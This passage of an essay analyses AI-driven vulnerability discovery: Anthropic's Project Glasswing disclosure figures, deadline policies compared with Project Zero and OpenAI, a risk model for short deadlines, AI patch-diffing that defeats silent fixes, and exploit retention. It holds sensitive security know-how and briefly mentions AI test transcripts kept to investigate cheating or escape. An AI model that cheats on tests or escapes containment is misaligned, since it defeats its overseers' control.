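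Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May: the normal 90-day period had barely begun, some makers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period has since ended for the May reports. Unannounced fixes still matter, because Anthropic has to search for them and may miss some. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws in September while its ledger listed only 202, a discrepancy that missed fixes don't explain.

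Such gaps give some support to security writer Bruce Schneier's criticism. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he called the shortage of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic can't responsibly publish details of unfixed flaws, and the ledger lets readers check them later. But Anthropic could reconcile its own totals without endangering anyone.

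Repairs go much faster when a company has paid staff and owns the code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. It has also reported 423 security fixes in one month, but that total may overlap with the 271 and can include flaws that people found without the model. It is therefore better evidence of how fast Mozilla can repair software than of what AI discovered. Companies that used Anthropic's scanning product on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed by November.

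Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers were also receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a VulnCheck count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

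Slower reporting leaves the finder holding more unreported flaws. Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or not worth reporting, but many were real flaws that Anthropic lacked the capacity to report. Thousands of confirmed flaws in widely used software would be very valuable to a spy agency. A finder that can't report flaws as quickly as it confirms them should consider scanning less and spending the money on repairs. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a gradual shift from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

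### Deadlines, embargoes and silent fixes

A fix protects the people who install it but also shows everyone else where the flaw was. Coordinated disclosure is meant to manage this conflict. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the public learns the details after users have had time to update. A deadline discourages the maker from leaving the flaw unfixed indefinitely.

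For years, researchers who reported a flaw usually waited 90 days before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, used to allow 90 days for a fix and then 30 more for users to install it. It now publishes 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Both Project Zero and Anthropic plan to shorten the wait. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares their schedules.

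| Policy | Publication if there is no fix | Full details if there is a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports made in 2026 | After 90 days | About 45 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | After 30 days if serious, 45 if not | Usually 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, now | After 90 days | 90 days after the report |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | After 60 days | 60 days after the report |
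| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | After 30 days | 30 days after the report |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | Usually when the maker agrees |

Project Zero's current rule gives software makers a reason to fix flaws early, because a fix released on day 20 leaves users 70 days before the details appear, while one released on day 85 leaves them five. Under Anthropic's rule, users get the same amount of time however late the fix comes, as long as it meets the deadline. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days under both Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Google Project Zero's earlier policy.

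The argument for shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic says that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and there is some evidence for this. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that makers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw for which another company, AISLE, had provided a fix well before Anthropic's report. But these examples only show defenders finding the same flaws. Attackers don't announce what they find, so nobody has a good estimate of how often they find the same flaws too.

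That missing number decides whether a short deadline helps. Suppose a fix takes two months without a deadline, and attackers have a chance $r$ of finding the flaw themselves in any month. If everyone keeps quiet, the chance that attackers know of it before the fix is

$$1 - (1-r)^2$$

Now suppose the finder publishes after one month, and a share $q$ of makers hurry and finish in time. For them the chance is only $r$. For the others the flaw becomes public with no fix, so attackers certainly know. The average is

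$$qr + (1 - q)$$

The deadline is safer only if $q$ is greater than $1 - r$. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw each month, more than 90% of makers must meet the deadline for it to be safer. If the chance is 50%, more than half must.

The calculation is simplified, because it treats a flaw that attackers know about for a day like one they know about for a month and ignores users who protect themselves after publication by switching off the affected feature. But maintainers are far below 90% at present. At most 39% of the flaws reported by May had a known fix in November, even though the software's makers had 90 days rather than 30. Strict 30-day deadlines would therefore probably do harm in volunteer projects unless attackers already find most of the same flaws. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up".

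Anthropic's exceptions reduce this danger. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. It suggests a patch where it can, and says it won't send a project a large batch of reports without first trying to agree on a pace. It has also given makers another 30 days for serious bugs that have already passed the old 90-day limit. This extension is sensible, but if Anthropic keeps extending its deadlines, makers will have less reason to take them seriously.

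Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Even if that is true, a serious flaw does more damage once they find it, which justifies asking for a faster repair. A missed deadline also does more harm when the flaw is serious, so an extension is most valuable for the flaws with the shortest deadlines.

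A longer embargo gives a struggling maintainer more time to write a fix. Until the fix is released, the threat comes from models that find the flaw independently, because AI systems that work from patches have nothing to read. After the release, exploit_agent and similar systems can compare the old and new code within hours, so withholding the written details slows down only the attackers who need the explanation.

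Patch-reading AI most undermines silent fixes, in which the maker repairs a flaw without saying that the update matters for security and hides the repair among hundreds of ordinary changes. This worked fairly well when a specialist had to study each change. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read 1,000 changes of 50,000 tokens each, including the surrounding code, for $50. Attackers can then find the concealed flaw, while the people who run the software don't know that they need to update quickly. Silent fixes still do little harm where updates install themselves within a day or two. For a program that administrators update by hand, a prominent warning is now better, preferably on the same day as the fix.

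### Publishing, withholding and deleting exploits

A finder can announce a flaw without publishing an exploit for it. In kernel tests by Jang and colleagues, a working proof of concept roughly doubled the best agent's successes, so withholding one can slow even attackers with good models. It also keeps defenders from using the exploit to check whether their alarms go off. The finder can often meet that need by sharing the exploit privately with security companies, or by publishing signs of an attack that don't reveal how to carry one out.

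How long to withhold an exploit should depend on how quickly people update. Anthropic's usual 30 days after a fix may be ample for a browser that updates itself. It is far too short for factory equipment that stops only once a year for maintenance, and Anthropic's policy allows a longer wait where a fix is hard to install or very many machines need it. Publishing an exploit also makes it available as training data, so the flaw may no longer be useful for testing future models.

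Neither OpenAI's disclosure policy nor Anthropic's sets a date for deleting exploits. The software's maker may need an exploit for a while to confirm that the fix works, and an assessor may need it to verify a test score. After that, the risk of theft usually outweighs the value of keeping it. A finished exploit chain against a phone or a browser can remain useful to criminals for months after the fix.

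Anthropic's ledger may offer a way to delete an exploit without losing the proof. Each report contains a hash of the proof-of-concept file, not the file itself, so Anthropic could destroy the file after the repair and readers could still check the report against the ledger. Readers could no longer run the exploit, so someone independent should run it before the file is destroyed and sign a record of the result.

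Deletion has to cover every copy, including transcripts, saved virtual machines, backups and the notes that agents keep between sessions. But testers need transcripts to investigate cheating or an escape, so they can't wipe everything on the day a fix appears. A workable rule is to set a deletion date for each file when the test creates it, and to require a written reason for keeping it longer. The rule should also cover spare exploit components, such as those XBOW kept ready for its Chrome chain.
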